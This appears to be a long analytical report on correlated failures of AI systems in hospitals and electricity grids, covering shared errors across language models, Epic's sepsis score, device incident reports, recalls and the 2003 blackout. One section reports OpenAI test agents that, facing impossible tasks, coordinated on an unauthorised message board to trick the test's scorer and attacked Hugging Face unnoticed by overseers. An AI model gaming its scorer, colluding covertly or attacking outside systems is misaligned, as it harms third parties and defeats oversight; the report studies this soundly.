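In the hospital example, the chance that all 100 fail in the same year is roughly β × 1%:

| Share of faults that are common to all (β) | Chance that ten or more hospitals fail in the same year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 13 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even if only 1% of faults are shared, a mass failure is about 1,300 times more likely than if none are. Reducing the shared fraction from 100% to 10% removes nine tenths of the risk, but a mass failure is still about 13,000 times as likely as it would be with independent faults.

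Experience is a poor guide to β. If β is 10%, there is a 99% chance that a decade will pass without a mass failure. During that decade the hospitals would have about nine separate faults between them, and their managers could easily conclude that faults are always separate.

Engineers therefore look for what the components share. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components if they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For hospital AI, the equivalent would be a list of sites with the same vendor, model version, update schedule and cloud provider. The NRC also warns that uncertainty in this analysis can lead engineers to overestimate the risk.

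A fault shared by every site causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers it everywhere at once. A sepsis score that goes wrong for patients with a rare blood disorder will fail at different hospitals on different days, but a faulty update can reach every site within minutes. Grids are more exposed to common triggers than hospitals, because one heatwave can give every forecasting model in a region the same unfamiliar weather, and one disturbance can make identical equipment disconnect together.

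### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Buying from different suppliers lowers β only if their products fail for different reasons. Software engineers found decades ago that this is hard to ensure. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

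Later theorists explained this by pointing out that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs share no code and are each wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors fell at random across all cases, both would be wrong in 0.01% of them. But if all the errors fall at random within the hardest tenth of cases, each program is wrong in 10% of those, and both are wrong in 1% of them. Both programs are then wrong in 0.1% of all cases, ten times as many as if the errors were spread across all cases.

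Language models have more in common than those programs did, because developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

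Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, so a hospital that bought both would have gained almost no variety from using two suppliers. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

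Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right and therefore more tempting. A question with one very tempting wrong answer would also lead people who had never met to give the same answer.

The measure also leaves out how often each model is wrong. Suppose two older models each miss 20% of cases and half of those misses are shared, so both miss 10%. Two newer models each miss 5% and share four fifths of their misses, so both miss 4%. The newer pair is safer even though its errors overlap more. But adding the second model helps less in the newer pair, because it catches only one in five of the first model's mistakes instead of one in two.

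In the same paper, Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank real CVs and then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. Some of those rejections were presumably correct. In a related simulation, firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of randomly chosen ones. A buyer may therefore do better with a more accurate model than with a more unusual one.

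Estimates based on pairs of models can also understate how often a larger group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Estimates from how often pairs failed together predicted only about 2%. With so few problems, the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a problem that no model can solve. If the models really were wrong, no vote among them could have found the right answer.

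*LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test, gives a more encouraging result. It compared the 100 cases that each model handled worst and found little overlap between models. These cases are closer to hospital work than mathematics problems are, and the result suggests that a second model could catch some of the first one's worst advice. But the comparison may understate the overlap, because if a model's score on a case varies by chance, even two runs of the same model would have different lists of worst cases.

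Nearly all these studies are about language models that answer questions. For hospitals that run the same version of a vendor's risk score, the uncertainty is instead whether their patients and records differ enough for a shared fault to do harm at some hospitals but not others.

### What a second opinion is worth

A hospital could ask several models about each case and combine their answers. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n opinions are worth only

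n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander take this formula from survey sampling. At a correlation of 0.5, three opinions are worth 1.5, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2.

Three studies give correlations to put into the formula. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used 568 forecasting questions. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) used 500 practical calculations. The last column applies the formula to their results:

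| Task | Who answered | Correlation of errors | Value of three opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates | The same small model, repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Rough estimates | Different small models | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| Forecasts | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.74 to 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Practical calculations | Five different models | 0.38 to 0.65 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Forecasts | People | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

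The rows are not strictly comparable, because some correlations are based on the size of the error and others on whether the answer was right. Still, asking the same model again adds almost nothing, while asking different models adds something, but less than asking different people. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found much the same when it had three copies of a model interpret a teammate's behaviour. Copies of Claude models were all wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been with independent errors. For a smaller OpenAI model, the figure was 3.5 times. In one test, four different Claude models made fewer joint mistakes than copies of the best one (7.5% compared with 9.0%), although they were less accurate individually.

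A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions and got 84.3% right, whereas the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, so they often outvoted the correct ones.

Voting has worked better in programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Combining models also helped in another experiment it cites, but less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Most of the benefit depended on which models the researchers combined.

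Choosing a checker from a different developer does not reliably prevent shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another developer's family of models shared as many errors with the model it was checking as one from the same family did. Replacing the first model's verdicts with the checker's brought the largest gain, 10 points, when the two models' mistakes were least alike, and only 3 points when they were most alike. That result comes from six combinations. A hospital would do better to run both models on its own past cases and count how often they are wrong about the same patient.

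*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that even models with different weights typically share instructions, sources of evidence and some training data. If a patient's record lists the wrong body weight, every model that reads the record starts from the same mistake. The software that combines the models' answers can also fail, and adding more models does not prevent that.

A doctor is in one respect a better check on a language model than a second model is, because some of a doctor's errors come from fatigue, which does not affect software. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a model trained on medical writing may absorb the rules of thumb that mislead doctors. It recommends that hospitals test doctors and models on the same cases, because both may make mistakes that go by the same name, such as overconfidence, but with different patients.

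### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-documented case of one fault reaching many hospitals at once came from a software update, not AI. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could no longer start properly and receive a correction over the network, so staff had to repair them by hand.

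The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that day that the effects on hospitals varied widely. Some had little or no trouble. Others had problems with medical technology, communications or outside suppliers, and some delayed or cancelled procedures or sent patients elsewhere. Outages at local emergency call centres also affected hospitals, so choosing different security software did not fully protect a hospital.

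This uneven damage doesn't fit the simple beta factor, which assumes that a shared fault hits everybody. If every fault at the 100 hospitals is shared but each one hits a random third of them, these faults must occur in 3% of years for each hospital to keep its 1% yearly risk. About 33 hospitals would then fail at once every 33 years or so, instead of all 100 failing once a century. Whether that is better depends on whether the other 67 hospitals can take the extra patients.

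A faulty AI model would probably be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because a risk score that is too low looks like any other low score. The fault might be easier to fix if the model runs on the supplier's servers, because nobody would have to visit a hospital. But a model that runs in one place can become unavailable to everyone at once. Two hospitals that buy note-writing tools from different companies could lose them on the same morning if both tools use the same AI provider and it has an outage.

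### The attack on Hugging Face

A faulty update can make computers fail together even if they have no contact with one another. AI agents can also act together by sharing discoveries, dividing up work and pursuing a common plan. The most detailed evidence comes from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

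The trouble began when some agents were given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and some found traces of other agents on a system they all used. One agent set up the main message board on July 8, and within hours more than 50 agents were posting on it. By the afternoon of July 11, most of the agents then active on the board were taking part in the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

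The agents had also organised themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and others passed on parts of their work. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

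Most of these agents were copies of one system. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) identifies the main model as an internal OpenAI model and estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, accounted for about 5% of the activity. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

The incident is only weak evidence that the agents cooperated because they had the same weights. Agents running a different model also joined in, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never posted on the board. The agents that did post had a way to communicate, and many also had an impossible task. Either of these might explain the cooperation better. Researchers could compare these explanations by repeating the test with mixed groups of models, and with and without a way to communicate.

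The agents in the incident also shared an error. Within hours they had found a way to fake the proof that they had completed their tasks. But after reading a paper about the test, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never added that check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it and attacked an outside company in the process. Having more agents greatly increased the effort but did not correct the mistake.

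Defenders can block a channel that agents use to coordinate, but only if they notice it. OpenAI controlled the system that ran the message board, but it did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reports. Greenblatt adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

The investigation also had a common-cause problem. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they left much of the reading to AI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. The investigators did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have caught it. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their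 report, though they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The incident is a poor guide to how often agents in hospitals or electricity companies would behave this way. The main model was an unusually persistent prototype, and its task was to break into software. An agent that drafts clinical notes has a different job and probably far fewer tools. But if a hospital lets many agents read and write in the same records system, they can leave messages for each other there, even if the hospital didn't intend it.

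## What has gone wrong with AI in hospitals

The failures researchers and regulators have recorded in hospitals are more ordinary than the attack on Hugging Face. The best documented is the poor performance of Epic's sepsis score, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as their example of a model that tests well and then fails in use. Reports to the FDA allege that a surgical navigation system misled surgeons about where their instruments were. People having heart attacks saw a normal rhythm on a home heart monitor because the device could not detect heart attacks. The evidence includes both careful measurements and allegations that no court has yet ruled on.

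### A sepsis score that missed most cases

Epic released its sepsis score in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and alerts staff when the score reaches a level the hospital chose. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had begun using the score, found little public information about how well it worked and no published independent test, so they decided to test it themselves.

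*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%. With the alert level set at 6, the prediction software flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

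For 1,000 admissions, 70 of them with sepsis, those rates give:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would still get no warning about two thirds of cases.

The 47 missed patients may still have been treated, because doctors look for sepsis with or without an alert. A more useful measure is how many patients the software found whom doctors had overlooked. Wong and colleagues counted 183 flagged patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about 5 in every 1,000 stays. The software flagged 38 patients in total for each of these.

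Some hospitals might accept this many false alerts because sepsis is often fatal. If a nurse needed five minutes to check each flagged patient, finding one overlooked case would take a little over three hours. But nurses and doctors who learn that seven out of eight alerts are false may develop what hospital staff call alert fatigue and stop responding promptly to any alerts, including the real ones.

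Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital would do first. It said their alert level suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher level would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

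The point about the 183 patients is fair. The point about tuning is weaker, because the alert level was within the range Epic recommended. It missed 67% of cases, and a higher level would have missed even more. Changing the alert level trades missed cases against false alarms, but it does not change the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

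### The wrong target

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had measured something different rather than miscalculated. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

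The software therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed could count as healthy in the training data, which is a serious flaw in a tool meant to find such patients. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and they did not credit the software for alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in.

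*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models predicted sepsis before treatment began. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the Epic model's accuracy was 62% when the researchers used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53%, hardly better than guessing, when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, suspects that some of the data the model relies on reflect a clinician's suspicion of sepsis.

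Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model in clinical practice and published evidence that it helped patients. The model could help even if its alerts mostly repeat what one doctor already suspects, because an alert may still lead a nurse or pharmacist to start treatment sooner. But such alerts would do little for a patient nobody suspects of having sepsis.

This kind of error can occur in any model trained on hospital records, because the records show what staff noticed, ordered and billed for. If the hospital has been overlooking certain patients, the model may learn to overlook them too. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because those records would have the same gaps.

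### One score, very different results

The same software can perform differently at different hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that independent tests of Epic's first sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of the range Epic itself reported. Some of this variation comes from the tests, because researchers defined sepsis differently. But Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network, where the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

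One possible explanation is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. If so, the software is least reliable at the hospitals that need it most. The pattern also means that a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the software will work well at another. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review that found that AI programs frequently do worse in varied clinical settings, even when there was strong evidence for them before they went on sale.

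A single event can affect a model at every hospital that uses it, even when the model's performance varies from hospital to hospital. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the total number of sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals rose sharply even though the hospitals had fewer patients than usual, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Nurses at Michigan Medicine said the number of alerts felt untenable.

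The software had not changed, but its developers had trained it before COVID-19 existed, and patients with the disease can look much like patients with bacterial sepsis. Some of the extra alerts may have been useful, because many of these patients were in danger. But they came at many hospitals in the same weeks, when staff had the least time to sort through them.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can train it on its own patients' records. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on organ damage in a patient with a suspected infection. Becker's Hospital Review quotes the company as saying that this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model.

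The new version of the sepsis model is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients at four US health systems, across 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92. When the alert level was set to catch 60% of cases, 7 to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with 13 to 26% for the second. Staff using the second version would therefore have to examine four to eight flagged patients to find one case, instead of seven to 14.

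The second version's results still differed a good deal from one health system to another:

| Health system | AUC | Alert level that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
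| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital cannot simply copy another's alert level. If Michigan had used Emory's level of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer.

The last column also matters. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour unless they have a blood count result, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. If those patients count as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to between 42% and 54%. Many of them were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert, but a hospital should not expect the software to find them.

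Testing a model that is already in use is also difficult. An alert may lead a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and researchers later use those orders to help decide whether the patient had sepsis. The model can then look more accurate because it influenced the doctor. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found that the rate of sepsis at the four health systems did not change noticeably after they began using the new version.

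In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running the second version without showing clinicians its scores. The software scored 198,494 visits at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.89, about the same as in the other study. At one alert level, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Per 1,000 visits, it caught 24 of 29 cases and raised 187 false alarms.

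The overall AUC overstates how well the model works for the patients in most danger. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. They very rarely had sepsis, and it is easy to give a low score to a patient with, for example, a sprained ankle. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital, who made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was only 0.75.

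Neither study tested whether the new version saves lives. Together they support using it as a prompt to look at a patient again, provided the hospital tests it on its own patients and has enough staff to deal with the false alarms.

In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. This was four years after the Michigan study and nearly three after the second version came out. The slow switch counts against the argument that a supplier can quickly correct a fault in every copy. The second version takes more work to install than an ordinary update. Mass General Brigham, for example, had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 patient visits.

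### The TruDi navigation system

The sepsis studies measured errors but did not identify any patients the software had harmed. The allegations about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, involve specific injuries, but it is much less clear that AI caused them.

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other harmful events afterwards. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

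Most of the injuries allegedly occurred after TruDi gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain.

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit alleges that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to get the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in parts of it. Reuters could not verify these claims because a court order keeps the supporting documents secret. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what the company measured. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi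 when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and the injuries.

Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years). But Reuters does not say how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. The rate of reports per operation would have risen more than fourfold if surgeons used TruDi twice as often after 2021, but would not have changed if they used it nine times as often.

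The FDA also warns that these reports often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about one incident, and that they are not enough on their own to assign blame. Staff may report more problems after hearing about earlier ones. The two strokes are not fully independent evidence, because the same surgeon performed both operations.

It is also unclear whether the AI played any part in locating instruments. Acclarent described software that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. TruDi was a navigation system before it had these features. A tracking fault could have come from older parts of the product, from how staff set it up, or from changes engineers made while adding the AI.

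Investigators could help determine whether AI made the surgery more dangerous by comparing injury rates per operation for the old and new versions, and by checking stored data for where the system showed the instruments. Until someone publishes such an analysis, the TruDi reports are a good reason to investigate but do not show that AI increased the danger.

Reuters found similar disputes about other products. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI to reduce false alerts, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It blamed some of the other reports on how data appeared on screen, and said that no patient came to harm. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, software for prenatal ultrasound, was labelling parts of the fetus incorrectly. That report mentioned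 no harm, and the software's owner, Samsung Medison, said that the report did not indicate a safety issue.

### Incidents across many devices

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices. Of these, 115 (about 8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The full count is a poor measure of how often AI goes wrong, because a device that contains AI can fail for unrelated reasons, such as a broken cable. The count of 115 may be too low, since a user who gets a wrong measurement may not know that software produced it.

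Researchers in Australia had already analysed a smaller set of reports in more detail, covering 266 incidents between 2015 and October 2021 that involved devices with machine learning. According to Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% involved problems in acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Someone was harmed in 16% of the incidents, and another 66% could have caused harm.

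Many of these incidents had nothing to do with a model's predictions. One type of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and most failures to capture data had mechanical causes, such as a scanner arm moving unexpectedly or a part breaking. Of the 43 incidents that harmed someone, 23 involved extra exposure to X-rays, often because staff had to repeat a scan.

The way people used the devices was the main problem in only 18 reports, but patients were harmed in ten of these (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 reports (13%) about problems with the device itself. In one case, a patient died after incorrect settings on an ultrasound machine hid signs of a failing heart valve and delayed the diagnosis. In another, a staff member planning radiotherapy on a small laptop screen accidentally moved the target area. A second person approved the plan without noticing, and the patient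 received radiation in the wrong place.

The difference between 56% and 13% probably exaggerates the danger of misuse. A broken machine usually leads to a report whether or not it hurts anyone, whereas staff who choose a wrong setting and correct it in time have little reason to tell the FDA. Manufacturers, who have an interest in blaming the user, filed 241 of the 266 reports.

The home heart monitors show how hard it can be to tell a device fault from a user error. Five people having heart attacks got a reading of "normal sinus rhythm". The readings may well have been correct, because the device detects irregular heartbeats, and a heart can beat regularly during a heart attack. The manufacturer attributed these incidents to user error, and its labelling said that the product could not detect heart attacks. But someone with chest pain may not know that a normal rhythm doesn't rule out a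 heart attack, and at least one of the five delayed getting help. A clear warning beside every normal result, rather than a better algorithm, might have prevented this.

### Recalls

Recalls are better evidence of a fault than incident reports, because a recall means somebody decided the product needed correcting or withdrawing. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%).

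In this study, 43% of recalls (79 of 182) came within a year of clearance, but only about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. The two figures are so far apart because most devices had no recalls, while those that did had three on average.

Lee and colleagues note that 43% is about double the figure for all devices that reach the market by the same route, which doesn't require tests on patients. They suggest the process may miss faults that show up early. Some of the difference could come from the age of the products. If the FDA cleared a device 18 months before the study ended, any recall in the data must have come within those 18 months. A group with many recent products will therefore seem to have many early recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

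Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason for a recall, accounting for 109 of the 182 recalls and about 935,000 units. Corrections were often slow. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

In this study, devices with no published evidence of clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as the type of company and medical specialty. That seems to support testing devices on patients before they go on sale. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern at first. Among its 903 devices, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

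The gap narrowed once Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of about 2 to 17% and 1 to 13%. Whether the device included hardware made a bigger difference. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

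The low recall rate for software could mean that it has few faults, that companies fix them quietly, or that nobody has found them. A company can often correct a program through a routine update, and Lee and colleagues could not count updates that the maker did not label as recalls. An algorithm that slightly underestimates the risk to certain patients is also harder to notice than a machine that overheats.

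Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push companies to launch products too early. It could also be that these companies sell more units, so more people have a chance to discover a fault.

Ren and colleagues' results on misuse agree with the Australian findings. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices that people had reportedly used in unexpected ways, compared with 31 of the other 872. A design that makes mistakes likely can therefore lead to a recall, even if the algorithm works as intended.

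### Errors in generated text

Studies based on the FDA's list cannot measure how often note-writing tools or chatbots cause harm, because the list includes no device that uses generative AI. Reuters reports that many patients use chatbots to diagnose themselves or to question a doctor's advice.

These tools can fail differently from a risk score. A language model can produce a false statement that reads like the rest of the text, which developers call a hallucination. In a clinical note, this might be a symptom the patient never mentioned or a medicine they don't take. The doctor who was in the room can catch the mistake, but only by reading the whole draft carefully, which takes some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

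The mistake is hard to find once it is in the record. If a hospital wrote 2,000 notes a day, and one in 1,000 contained a dangerous error that the doctor overlooked, it would add two such errors to its records every day. The next doctor would have no particular reason to doubt the note. An auditor who judged the patient's care from the notes might also see nothing wrong. To measure the problem, a hospital would have to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the conversations.

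### Why nobody knows the total

There is no complete register of harm from hospital AI. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, the United States has no central reporting requirement for cases in which faulty AI leads to poor care. The FDA's incident database covers only medical devices, which leaves out much of the AI in hospitals, and the agency says that even its list of AI devices is incomplete.

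Most of what is known about the sepsis score came from university hospitals, which had the data and expertise to test it. Wong and colleagues note that health systems often start using such tools without testing them on their own patients. A small hospital could use a much worse model for years without anyone measuring its errors.

The FDA has also lost some of the people best able to find faults. According to Reuters, one of its units employed about 40 AI scientists in early 2025. They tried to "break" the models in new devices and checked whether performance got worse over time. About 15 of them left or lost their jobs that year. Two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers. The health department says the agency applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

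Even a full list of errors would not show how much harm AI causes, because doctors without AI make mistakes too. A radiologist who misses a tumour while using AI might have missed it anyway. To measure the software's effect, researchers have to compare similar patients treated with and without it, as the Swedish and Kenyan trials did. Such trials are rare. A 2026 paper is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

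Without trials, even a large effect could go unnoticed. MetroHealth, the Cleveland hospital in the study of Epic's second version, had 168 deaths among patients with sepsis in just over a year. That number could easily vary by a dozen or more from year to year by chance, so nobody could detect a change of one death. But a change of one death a year, in the same direction, at each of the 731 hospitals using the second version would mean 731 more or fewer deaths a year.

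## What has gone wrong, and could, with AI in electricity networks

There is no known case of investigators reliably attributing an outage to AI used in running a grid, even though a blackout is far harder to overlook than one extra death a year at a hospital. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic)* sorts 15 major blackouts from 2025 into seven types of cause. These include extreme weather, damaged infrastructure and malfunctioning protection or control systems, but not AI.

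Databases of AI incidents can give a different impression when they include problems caused by data centres' power use. OECD's *AI Data Center Power Surge Threatens US Grid Stability and Consumer Costs* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, counts the sudden disconnection of data centres as an AI incident. The trouble came from how much power the data centres used and how abruptly they stopped using it, and would have been the same if their computers had been doing work unrelated to AI.

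The clean record is only mildly reassuring. Operators rarely let AI act on the high-voltage grid by itself, so it has had few chances to cause an outage there. Investigators might also attribute an AI failure to something else, as the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards, did with an earlier software failure. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". By that reasoning, if AI gave an operator bad advice, the official cause might be poor training, or a decision to install software that nobody had tested properly.

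AI is also moving closer to daily grid operations. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes Genie, software that makes recommendations to California's grid operator when companies ask to take equipment out of service. Staff still make the decision. Genie could plausibly make the mistake of recommending approval for two outages that are harmless separately but leave the grid vulnerable if they overlap.

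For now, the best evidence of how AI could cause an outage comes from failures of ordinary automation.

### The silent alarm in Ohio

The blackout of August 14, 2003, affected about 50 million people in Ontario and the midwestern and north-eastern United States, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Its official report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes what happened that afternoon in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

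Shortly after 2:14 p.m., FirstEnergy's software stopped sounding alarms and showing messages when important equipment went wrong. The operators did not notice, because they would also have seen no alarms if everything had been working normally, and the software had no alarm for its own failure. It was still collecting correct readings, so if the operators had known about the problem, they could have checked the screens one by one to see what was happening.

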